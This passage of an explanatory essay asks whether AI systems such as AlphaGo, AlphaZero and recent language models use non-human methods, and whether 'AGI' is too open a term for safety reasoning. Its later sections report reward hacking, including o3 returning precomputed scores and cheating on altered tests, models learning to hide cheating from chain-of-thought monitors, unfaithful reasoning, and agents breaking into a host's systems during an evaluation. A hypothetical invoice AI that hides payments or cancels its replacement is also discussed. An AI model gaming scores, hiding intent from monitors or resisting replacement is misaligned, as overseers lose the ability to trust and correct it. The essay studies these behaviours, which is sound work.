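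The move also seems to have been good. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo, a later Go program, would have exchanged one pair of moves first and then played the same move. This is only moderate support, because KataGo learned by similar methods and may share some of AlphaGo's errors.

AlphaGo won the match 4–1. Lee won game four with the help of his move 78, which surprised people about as much as AlphaGo's move 37 had. Google gave both moves a probability of 1 in 10,000. That figure measures how rarely people play a move, not whether a person could find it, so using it to call move 37 non-human would mean calling Lee's most famous move non-human too.

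### Why AlphaGo's play could look slack

In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top player, by half a point, the smallest possible margin. VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (2017) reports Demis Hassabis's explanation after the game, which was that AlphaGo tries to maximise its probability of winning rather than its margin, so it takes what it estimates to be the safest path.

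Suppose one move has a 90% chance of winning by 20 points and another has a 95% chance of winning by half a point, and that a loss with either would be by one point. A player who cared about the average margin would choose the first move, but AlphaGo would choose the second because it is more likely to win. Someone watching would see AlphaGo turn down about 20 points for no apparent reason.

Some of AlphaGo's slack moves have nothing to do with avoiding risk. If it is sure to win by 2.5 points near the end of a game, it can give away two of them and still be sure to win. Both results score +1, so nothing in its training favours the larger margin.

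The same objective produces worse moves when the program is losing. In *Wishful Thinking*, Kierulf gives the example of moves 87 and 161 in game four, which AlphaGo played once it no longer had a clear path to victory. Both were threats that Lee could easily refute, and they either lost points or reduced AlphaGo's later opportunities. A human professional who was slightly behind would probably have kept the game close and waited for a mistake. But AlphaGo's objective counts a loss by 30 points the same as a loss by one, so it does not directly reward keeping the game close.

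Tournament players also get nothing extra for a large win, so AlphaGo's objective is arguably the same as theirs. But people use points as a guide because they cannot estimate their chance of winning precisely, and they have learned to find some moves embarrassing. In *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo*, Fan says that professionals would find one of Black's moves in a game the program played against itself "soft". In another sequence, Black gains four points at the side but makes White strong and influential. DeepMind comments that most players would reject this at once to avoid the "ignominy", but AlphaGo judged it worthwhile to keep White's stones separated, and it slowly wore down White's influence until it had a winning advantage.

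### What changed when DeepMind dropped human games

AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* how they gave it the rules and a single neural network with random weights, which served as both the policy network and the value network. The program played against itself, using search to choose its moves. Training then adjusted the network to bring its move probabilities closer to the search's choices and its estimates of who would win closer to the actual results. Each improved network made the next round of searches better.

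AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in about three days, with 1,600 simulations for each move. After 36 hours it outperformed the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) attributes the improvement to the program no longer being limited by human knowledge.

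Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to predict human experts' moves. It predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within the first day of its own training. Silver and colleagues think this may mean that AlphaGo Zero had learned a strategy that differs in kind from human play. The result shows that a stronger player can play less like a human expert, but it does not show how much less.

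AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what people know about Go. After three hours of training, it captured stones greedily, as human beginners do. By 19 hours, its games showed the basic principles of territory, influence and keeping groups of stones alive. It also found several joseki, the standard corner sequences that professionals study. At 47 hours, the corner sequence it played most often was the 3–3 invasion, which is common among professionals, but it later preferred a previously unknown variation.

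A ladder is a sequence in which one player repeatedly threatens to capture a stone and the other extends it in a zigzag, sometimes across the entire board. People learn about ladders in their first Go lessons, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training. The original AlphaGo avoided this difficulty because its designers supplied the result of each ladder as part of the input.

AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained it separately for each game and tested it in matches of 100 games:

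| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo, the 2017 computer champion | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero after three days of training | 60 | 0 | 40 |

AlphaZero's objective was slightly different because chess and shogi games can end in a draw. It maximised the expected result, with a draw worth 0, instead of the probability of winning. The training method was fairly general, but the trained networks were not. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

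AlphaZero independently discovered the 12 chess openings that people play most often in a large online database, and played each of them frequently during training. This suggests that those openings are popular because of something about chess itself, not just because players copy each other. But the openings were selected because humans play them, so the finding provides little evidence about how much of AlphaZero's play had no human counterpart.

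### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

A program could play familiar openings for reasons that no chess player would recognise. McGrath and colleagues, in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), looked for human concepts inside AlphaZero's network. They used probing, in which researchers record the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a position. They then fit a simple formula that uses those numbers to predict something a chess player would notice, such as how safe the king is. If the formula also works on new positions, the activations contain information about king safety.

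Many human concepts could be predicted from AlphaZero's activations, although it had never seen a human game and its objective did not reward human-like play. These concepts became predictable at around the same time that its knowledge of openings grew rapidly. Without starting from a list of known concepts, McGrath and colleagues also found several factors in the activations that people could interpret.

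A well-known weakness of probing is that a network may contain information it does not use. A successful probe for king safety therefore does not show that AlphaZero uses king safety to choose moves. Still, we would not expect to find so many human concepts this easily if its internal workings were completely alien.

Schut and colleagues, in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people lack. They compared its games with human games using spectral analysis, which separates data into patterns of variation, and found features in AlphaZero's games that were missing from the human games. They then used records of AlphaZero's training to pick out complex positions, and extracted new concepts from them without specifying in advance what to look for.

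Four of the world's best grandmasters studied positions that illustrated these concepts. The researchers concluded that people can understand and apply the concepts. If so, part of AlphaZero's superhuman knowledge was knowledge that people could acquire but had not yet. But the sample was very small, and all four were exceptional players. The researchers also say they found only a subset of all possible concepts, and knowledge that people can learn from example positions may be the easiest kind to extract. The study does not show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is beyond human understanding.

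*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021, using a superhuman Go program to judge the quality of each move. Professionals made significantly better decisions after AlphaGo's victory over Lee. They also made more novel decisions, which may explain part of the improvement.

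The timing fits professionals having learned from AI, but a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes. Players may also have mainly copied the programs' most highly rated moves, which a similar program would rate highly too. Lee (2024), in *8 years later*, describes players around the world doing more than copying, using AlphaGo to look for new moves, strategies and ideas. Even copying would mean that people were willing to play moves their teachers had discouraged.

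### Superhuman programs that people can beat

KataGo learns mainly by playing against itself, as AlphaGo Zero did, and plays far better than any person against ordinary opponents. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang and colleagues trained another program solely to beat it. That program's most effective strategy is to get KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surround and capture the ring. KataGo usually responds to the danger too late.

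More search was not enough to solve the problem. The attack could still win when KataGo used 10 million simulations per move, over 6,000 times as many as AlphaGo Zero used in its first training run. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the strategy and won convincingly against several superhuman programs without computer help, so the weakness is not unique to KataGo.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a newly trained attacker still won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version, which used 4,096 simulations per move. After the developer added more positions, another attacker won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even at 65,536 simulations per move. The original attack won more often against a KataGo without this training, so the defence seems to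 have helped. But it did not remove the weakness, which appears in positions that a human can easily play correctly.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the programs. The attackers could practise against an opponent that never learned from its defeats, whereas a professional would become suspicious after losing a few ring-shaped groups. People may well have blind spots that a patient enough opponent could find, but nobody can run the same experiment on them. Even so, the programs' blind spots are evidently not where people would expect them. A person with anything like KataGo's general strength would not lose a large group this way, so nobody would predict this weakness from watching KataGo win ordinary games.

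### Result, method or aim

The ring attack is the best evidence that these programs use non-human methods. If KataGo judged the safety of stones as people do, it would probably not make mistakes that amateurs avoid. The programs also learn in a way that has no human equivalent. Someone who played five games of Go a day for 50 years would finish about 91,000, less than a fiftieth of what AlphaGo Zero played in three days.

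"Alien" seems too strong for how these systems chose moves. AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue did against Kasparov, because its networks were better at selecting and judging them. Its designers thought this was perhaps closer to how people play. AlphaZero searched 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. No person could search that many, but the activations of AlphaZero's network include many concepts that chess players would recognise.

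Some of the programs' moves were non-human when first played, but were no longer non-human once professionals adopted them. Move 37 looked like a mistake to experts for a while, but it does not seem to have been beyond their understanding.

There is much less evidence that the programs had non-human aims. Schut and colleagues mention a difference in motivation, since AlphaZero learns to evaluate positions assuming that both sides play optimally. A grandmaster might prefer a slightly worse move that sets a particular opponent a difficult problem. But both are trying to win, and board games are a poor test for bigger differences in aims because their rules define winning exactly and the designers could train the programs directly to win.

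## Do today's general-purpose models find non-human solutions?

Unlike AlphaZero, which trained without any human games, the language models behind today's chatbots start from an enormous amount of human writing. Developers first train them to predict this text, which makes them more likely to produce solutions that people would give. Further training by reinforcement learning can then move them away from those solutions.

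### How the two stages pull

The prediction stage rewards imitating people whether or not their methods are good. Suppose 90% of written solutions to a type of problem use method A and 10% use method B. Training penalises the model by −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the text that came next. The average penalty is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 90% and B 10%, even if B works better.

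In the second stage, the model attempts problems and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Developers often add a penalty for moving far from the model's original probabilities. With the usual form of this penalty, training would ideally end at

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

where r is a method's average reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If a right answer is worth 1, and A is right 50% of the time and B 80% of the time, the results are:

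| Strength of the penalty (β) | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 90% | 10% |
| 1 | 87% | 13% |
| 0.1 | 31% | 69% |
| 0.05 | 2% | 98% |

Human habits still matter when the penalty is weak, because a method that starts with zero probability stays at zero. In practice, a model also has to happen to produce a method before training can reward it, much as AlphaGo's search had to try a strange move before it could learn the move's value.

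Researchers disagree about how far the second stage, reinforcement learning, goes beyond the first. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, giving them many attempts at each problem. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but with enough attempts the original models solved at least as many problems. This suggests that the training mostly made models better at choosing among methods they already had. But the models were fairly small, and the result may not hold for systems trained with far more reinforcement learning.

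The source of the reward also affects whether models find non-human solutions. When people rate the answers, training favours whatever the raters like, which may well be the familiar solution. Training should push models away from human solutions most strongly where a computer can check the result, as in mathematics and programming.

### Algorithms from AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) searches for solutions using a language model and an automatic evaluator. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how it keeps a population of programs, each of which encodes a possible solution to a problem. The language model modifies some of the better programs, the evaluator scores the new versions, and the cycle repeats. The language model has habits learned from human-written code, but the evaluator, which the user typically supplies, scores programs regardless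 of whether they resemble anything a person would write.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices, or grids of numbers. The textbook method takes 64 multiplications, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, takes 49. AlphaEvolve's method takes 48 and works for complex numbers. People had not found it in more than fifty years, but a patient person can check it with ordinary algebra.

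AlphaEvolve got its results with human guidance. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used it spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would lead it to valid solutions, partly because they often could not state in advance everything a solution had to satisfy.

### A counterexample that experts did not expect

In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős showed that points on a suitably scaled square grid have slightly more than n such pairs. He conjectured that no arrangement has many more, and that the maximum is n^(1+o(1)), where the exponent approaches 1 as n grows. The model proved that for some fixed ε greater than 0 there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) such pairs.

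Nine mathematicians checked and simplified the proof. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, say that most experts had probably believed the conjecture. They also explain which parts of the argument were new. In simplified form, it works as follows:

1. Treat points on the plane as complex numbers. If u is a number of length 1, then the points x and x + u are one unit apart.
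2. Find a number system that contains many numbers of length 1. Each of them gives a way to shift a point by one unit and land on another number in the same system.
3. Take a large but limited set of points from that system. Many shifts lead out of the set, but if there are enough length-1 numbers, the shifts that stay inside still give many pairs that are one unit apart.
4. Repeat this in a sequence of more and more complicated number systems, chosen so that the supply of length-1 numbers grows fast enough to outweigh everything that works against it.

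Erdős's grid is the simplest case, where the number system is built from whole numbers and i, the square root of −1. Mathematicians had also already counted length-1 numbers in one fixed system, and they knew how to build the required sequence of systems. The new step was to let the system's complexity grow without limit. Alon and colleagues write that even the idea of using such systems to look for counterexamples was "not altogether new".

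The result was therefore non-human in that people had not found it and mostly expected the opposite. The method largely used human ideas, in a combination that people had not made work. It was a little odd in places, since the model used a harder version of the number systems than it needed, for unclear reasons, and one step was "unnecessarily subtle". The mathematicians' simpler version gives an exponent of about 1 + 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸. For that bound to guarantee even twice as many pairs as points, n would need more than 10³⁶ digits. No one could have discovered this construction by drawing it, though mathematicians routinely prove that objects exist that they could never draw.

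People also learned from the proof quickly. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that people substantially improved the result within weeks. Four mathematicians used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture. Similarly, move 37 stopped being foreign to professional Go players once they had studied it.

### Hundreds of results at once

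A single famous proof could be luck, so a fixed set of problems is more informative. For *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI, which measures AI progress, worked with the mathematician Thomas Bloom to select 68 of the most interesting and difficult Erdős conjectures that were open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The checker confirms that the submission proves exactly the right statement, and it would accept a proof that no mathematician could follow.

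Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%) in the first tests, with a budget of $300 per problem. By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 in total, so that figure is not a score for any one system. Many of those solutions came from OpenAI's release of 6 October, which used a different, unreleased model and did not follow the benchmark's rules.

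That release contained 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model, so the published results cover roughly 9% of them. An average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time.

Verification is still incomplete. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reported that 127 problems, about a third, had Lean code at release. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026) gave 42% a few days later, and Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still gave about 42% in late November. Infobae also reported that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct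 or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction in two others that depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 more.

Even a valid Lean proof may not match the paper it comes with. In September the same OpenAI model produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge compared the paper with its Lean code and found that they do not match. Hansen thinks the code probably does solve the problem, but by a different argument from the paper's. OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

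### Familiar methods or strange ones?

The most celebrated of the October results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Under the Riemann hypothesis, all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. The model's 199-page paper proves that none has a real part above 7/8. Previously, nobody had proved such a bound for any number below 1. This result does have a Lean proof, which an outsider has replicated.

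Frank Calegari, a number theorist whom Leech and colleagues quote, called it a strong intermediate result "that no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH" (the full Riemann hypothesis). But the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible, and one commentator saw little originality in it. If this is right, the model used known methods to prove something experts had thought was out of reach.

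Another manuscript contains a proof that, if correct, would settle whether any algorithm can decide if an equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had hoped to get the answer from the 1970 answer to the same question for whole numbers, but they could not find a suitable way to define whole numbers in terms of fractions. The model's proof does not need such a definition. This is better evidence of a departure from the human approach, although the proof depends on two other results from the same release that nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote.

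Other mathematicians mainly say that the papers are hard to read. Melissa Lee of Monash University writes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague could not make sense of the paper on one of his favourite problems. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University described some of the manuscripts as AI slop, according to Infobae, though Hector Pasten in Chile found that those he looked at were better at citing other people's work. Wouter van Doorn, who works on Erdős problems in his spare time, told Quanta that LLMs are clearly better at mathematics than he is, but that the proofs he ends up writing are simpler and more general than ChatGPT's.

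An unreadable paper is weak evidence of an alien method, because it may just be badly written or very long. Mathematics produced by people can also be too much for any one person to understand. The classification of finite simple groups fills tens of thousands of pages, and according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, no human had fully understood it. However, in *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) refers to "clever new ideas" in the papers that mathematicians have yet to understand, and some of these ideas may be stranger than the ones experts have understood so far. The published sample also leaves out the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve, which might show better than its successes how its abilities differ from a mathematician's.

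### How a model adds 36 and 59

A model's explanation of a calculation can also differ from how it did the calculation in primary-school arithmetic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They replaced parts of the network with a more interpretable approximation and tracked which internal features influenced which others.

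The model used two paths in parallel. One estimated the size of the answer, combining "about 36" and "about 60" to get roughly 92. The other worked out the last digit from the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The only number within five of 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together give the exact answer.

When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. It had learned to explain addition from people's explanations. But it had to develop its own way of calculating, because training rewards a correct prediction of "95" equally whatever method the network uses. So the prediction stage makes a model's output more like human writing without necessarily making its internal method human.

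Kantamneni and Tegmark's *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) describes an odder method in three other models, which represent numbers as positions on a helix, a shape like a coiled spring, and add them by an operation that resembles turning the hands of a clock.

These methods are not clearly non-human. Many people estimate the size of a sum and know by heart that 6 plus 9 is 15, and nobody can observe how their own neurons retrieve that fact. The clearer difference is that a person adding on paper actually carries the 1, whereas the model did not. The Anthropic study's replacement network only approximates the real one, and the researchers say their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

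### Does the reasoning stay readable?

Many recent models write a working text, called a chain of thought, before their final answer. Reinforcement learning usually rewards only the answer, so nothing directly requires the chain of thought to remain understandable.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning without first showing it worked examples. The model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek could make the reasoning more consistent by rewarding the model for staying in one language, but this slightly worsened its performance. Schoen and colleagues, in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), found passages in which OpenAI's o3 repeated words such as "disclaim" and "vantage" in ways that have no ordinary meaning.

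But much of the reasoning remains in plain language. Alon and colleagues quote a passage from the reasoning behind the unit-distance proof about whether the enormous complexity of certain solutions is "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples". A mathematician might have written the same note. This is a selected passage, though, and OpenAI has published much less about its later results. For the October release, it summarized the model's attempts at only ten problems.

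A model's reasoning can be readable and still omit something that influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic asked models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one of the answers. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Further reinforcement learning raised the rate at first, but it soon levelled off well below 50%.

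Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported more encouraging results in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). A second model that read the first one's reasoning was much better at catching it cheating on programming tasks than one that saw only its actions. But when they trained the first model not to express an intention to cheat, it learned to cheat without expressing it. The two studies are compatible, because a model may need to write out a complicated plan to carry it out but can use a hint without writing anything.

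### Raising the score without doing the task

In the cheating that Baker and colleagues studied, the aim may be non-human, since the model works towards a score rather than what the person wanted. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reports how often this happens. OpenAI's o3 cheated in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) at a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7%) at a broader set of software tasks. METR thought one reason for the difference might be that models could see the scoring code in the research tasks. Asked to make a program faster, for example, o3 found and returned the correct answer that the scoring program had already calculated.

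*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) also measured this behaviour, using programming tests altered to contradict the written instructions, so that a model could pass only by ignoring the instructions. GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on one version. How often models cheated depended heavily on the wording of the instructions, so neither this figure nor METR's is a fixed property of a model. In July 2026 the problem went beyond test scores when OpenAI agents taking a security evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

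People game targets too. The student who offers the janitor a barometer is doing much the same thing as o3, and models have been trained on plenty of human writing about cheating. The high rates show that a model can pursue the score when it conflicts with the task, but not that it generally aims for the score. When METR asked o3 whether its behaviour matched what the user intended, it answered no ten times out of ten. It seems that o3 could represent the user's aim, but that this was not enough to make it act on that aim.

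### Evidence that models resemble people

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) argues that different systems may converge on the same ways of representing the world if there are only a few good ones. Huh and colleagues gave pictures to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models, then compared which items each model treated as similar. For instance, if a vision model puts a photo of a lake closest to photos of rivers, a language model might put the lake caption closest to the river captions. Better language models agreed more with the vision models, although neither kind had learned from the other's data.

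The agreement was low in absolute terms, at about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and Huh and colleagues say they do not know whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. Both kinds of model also learned from data made by people, who choose what to photograph and write about, so the models may partly be converging on human interests.

Other studies compare models with brains directly. In *The neural architecture of language* (2021), Schrimpf and colleagues used language models' responses to sentences to predict the brain activity of people who read or heard the same sentences. Models that were better at predicting the next word were also better at predicting brain activity, and on one dataset the best model predicted nearly all the variation that could be predicted.

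Feghhi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed this kind of evidence in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* and found some of it much weaker than it looked. Brain activity changes slowly, so if researchers test their predictions on moments close to the ones they fitted, almost any slowly changing signal will predict it well. On such a test, a trivial measure of closeness in time predicted brain activity better than the language models did. On a stricter test, sentence length and word position explained much of an untrained model's success. Even a good prediction of brain activity does not show that a model and a brain use the information in the same way.

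Language models may resemble brains in organisation as well as in representation. According to global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, many specialised processes in the brain work in parallel, and a limited workspace makes a small part of their results available to all the others. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported finding structure resembling such a workspace in a language model. This resemblance concerns how information is shared, so a model could have it and still add 36 and 59 without carrying the 1.

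## Is "AGI" too open a term for reasoning about safety?

When an AI correctly adds 36 and 59, the answer does not show whether it carried the 1. Calling a system an AGI leaves out much more about how it works. Most definitions of the term specify what the system can achieve, and systems with very different designs could achieve it. One could therefore object that the term is too open for anyone to reason about whether such a system would be safe.

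### The complaint as an argument

People more often complain that "AGI" is vague. In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (Filan, 2022), Ngo, a safety researcher, defined AGI by performance comparable to people's on a wide range of tasks, but admitted that this was not very precise. Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers in early 2022 and, in *Interviews*, a summary of the results, uses "AGI" for advanced AI but calls the label imprecise.

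The complaint about safety would apply even if everyone agreed exactly which tasks an AGI must do and how well. It seems to have no standard statement, so the following version is a reconstruction:

1. To call a system an AGI is to say what results it can get on a wide range of tasks.
2. Systems with different designs and training could get those results.
3. Such systems could behave differently in situations where nobody has tested them.
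4. Whether a system is safe depends partly on what it does in those situations.
5. So knowing that a system is an AGI does not tell us whether it is safe.

One of Gates's interviewees, an anonymous computational neuroscientist, made points close to parts of this argument but did not object to the term. In *Interview with cvgig* (2022), Gates suggested that highly intelligent systems would have an incentive to avoid being shut off, and the neuroscientist replied that this was "very dependent on the objective function". They also worried that tiny changes to a picture can radically change an image-recognition network's answer, which is very different from how human vision works. This is an existing case of step 3, since a network can match people on ordinary pictures but differ from them on altered ones. However, the neuroscientist also thought that many forms of general AI could be "not all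 that different from an ordinary person". Gates, not the neuroscientist, raised the possibility that AI might find "alien ways" of doing things.

Gates chose 92 of the 97 interviewees at random from researchers who had submitted papers to two large machine-learning conferences. The interviewees were split on whether AI would fail to do what its designers intended and whether this would be dangerous. Some who disagreed with these concerns expected the problem to be solved during normal development. Others thought that testing would catch it, or that designers would not choose an objective that caused it. Knowing that a system is an AGI does not settle whether any of these claims is true, so some of the disagreement may come from people imagining different systems. It may also reflect first reactions, since Gates says in a comment on *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* that most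 interviewees had not thought much about the future more than 50 years ahead.

### An example with fifteen situations

Suppose a company wants an AI to pay its invoices, and only 15 situations can arise. In each one, the AI either acts or doesn't. A policy specifies what the AI would do in all 15, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible policies.

The company tests the system in 10 of the situations. The system passes every test, asking a manager before paying any invoice above $10,000 and paying the smaller ones immediately. Each test halves the number of policies that fit its behavior, so 2⁵ = 32 remain.

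The company then assumes that the system will treat an unfamiliar invoice as it treated tested invoices of similar value. This settles three of the five remaining situations:

| Untested situation | What the assumption predicts |
|---|---|
| Does it ask before paying $50,000 to a new supplier? | Yes |
| Does it ask before paying 9,000 Kuwaiti dinars, worth nearly $30,000? | Yes |
| Does it ask before paying a $200 invoice that arrives at night? | No |
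| Does it obey a director who tells it to hide a payment from the auditors? | Nothing |
| Does it cancel the purchase of the program that will replace it? | Nothing |

Now only 2² = 4 policies fit. In general, if tests settle *t* of *n* situations and an assumption settles *a* others, 2^(n−t−a) policies remain.

But the assumption may be false. If the system ignores the currency and reads only the number on the invoice, it will pay the 9,000 dinars without asking. Its actual policy is then one of the 28 that the company has just ruled out. The company was better off with 32 possibilities, because it was still aware that it couldn't predict what the system would do with the dinars.

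The two situations that the assumption does not settle are also the most important for safety. This overlap is probably common in practice. Dangerous situations are often hard to test because they are rare or costly to stage, and if they differ from ordinary work, we learn little about them from ordinary tests.

If the company learns that its system is an AGI, it learns about the system's abilities. For example, the system can probably understand exchange rates and what auditors are for. But it might still deceive the auditors, so all four policies remain possible.

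Still, the term "AGI" supports some conclusions about safety. If a system can do everything a biochemist can do, someone who controls it could probably use it to make a poison, whatever its design. Some social effects also depend mainly on performance. In *Interview with David Duvenaud* (Gates, 2022), a machine-learning researcher expected most people to become economically marginal once there was AGI more reliable and useful than the average worker. One can reach that conclusion from the system's abilities and cost, without knowing how it works.

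Duvenaud also compares people's future to the position of monkeys, who have no say over what happens to them because primates produced something slightly smarter and "very slightly unaligned". This conclusion is about what the more intelligent beings will choose to do, and it depends on their being unaligned. If they were very capable but wanted what the monkeys wanted, the monkeys would have much less to worry about. The reconstructed argument is therefore stronger against predictions of what an AGI will do than against predictions of what people could do with one.

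Calling the invoice system "human-level" wouldn't help, because all the remaining policies produce the same good test results. If "human-level" meant no better than people, that would limit the system's abilities and so perhaps the damage it could do, but even a bookkeeper of ordinary ability can hide a payment.

"Human-like", by contrast, describes how the system thinks or what motivates it. If that description were true in the relevant respects, the company could use its knowledge of bookkeepers to predict what the system would do. People who hear "human-level" may picture a bookkeeper and make the same predictions, but the term gives them no good reason to.

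### Why an open term might be the right one

Some people would accept most of this argument but deny that it counts against "AGI". Nobody knows exactly what the most advanced systems will be like. If the possibilities vary widely, a term that leaves them open is more accurate than one that suggests a familiar kind of mind.

In *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds* (1984), the philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman expected many discontinuities, with different systems having different combinations of abilities. He thought it was a mistake to look for a single boundary between things with minds and things without them, and he also rejected the idea of a smooth scale from simple minds to complex ones. On this view, we need to know which abilities a system has and how they fit together, because saying that it has a mind, or how far up a scale it is, isn't very informative.

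In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, warned against saying either that all minds do something or that none do. Even if we count only minds that someone could specify in a trillion bits or less, there are about 2 to the power of a trillion specifications. A claim about all such minds therefore has that many chances to be false, and a claim that at least one of them has some property has as many chances to be true.

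The same reasoning applies to the 32 policies. Half of them include hiding the payment, so it is false that every system that passes the tests will be honest with the auditors, and also false that none will. Even a perfect definition of "AGI" would not make either claim true unless it mentioned honesty.

Murray Shanahan's essay *Conscious Exotica* (2016) places possible minds on two axes, one for how human-like they are and the other for their capacity for consciousness. Human-likeness varies across these minds, and we have to study a system to find out how human-like it is. This seems like a good reason not to put human-likeness in the name of the field's goal, unless human-likeness is the goal.

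This defence succeeds against the charge that "AGI" is misleading, but it gives no way to predict how a particular AGI will behave.

### What Yudkowsky inferred from AlphaGo

In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins*, Yudkowsky (2016) argued that people can predict something about a very able system without understanding its methods. He wrote the piece after AlphaGo's second win against Lee Sedol. Professionals had thought Lee was doing well in positions that AlphaGo went on to win, perhaps because they were looking for a visible lead in territory while AlphaGo maximized only its probability of winning.

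He used this to illustrate "edge instantiation". The best solution under a given objective often lies at an extreme of what is possible and lacks features that people expect of a normal solution. For example, suppose a program divides a driver's 10-hour shift between delivering parcels and checking the van. The driver delivers four parcels an hour, and the program's objective counts only parcels. It will choose 10 hours of deliveries and no checks. If the company requires at least half an hour of checks, the program will choose exactly half an hour.

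A person would probably have allowed more time for checks, because they care about the brakes as well as the parcels. The brakes have no effect on the program's score, so it gives up any amount of checking for even one more parcel.

Not every objective leads to an extreme solution. Suppose tired drivers make mistakes that take time to correct, and a driver who drives for h hours delivers 4h − h²/4 parcels. Driving for 8 hours is then best, because it delivers 16 parcels, compared with 15 for 10 hours, and leaves 2 hours for checks. Yudkowsky claims only that many kinds of optimisation problem have their best solutions at the edge of the available options. Whether a particular AGI would choose extreme solutions depends on its objective and its options, and the term "AGI" doesn't specify either.

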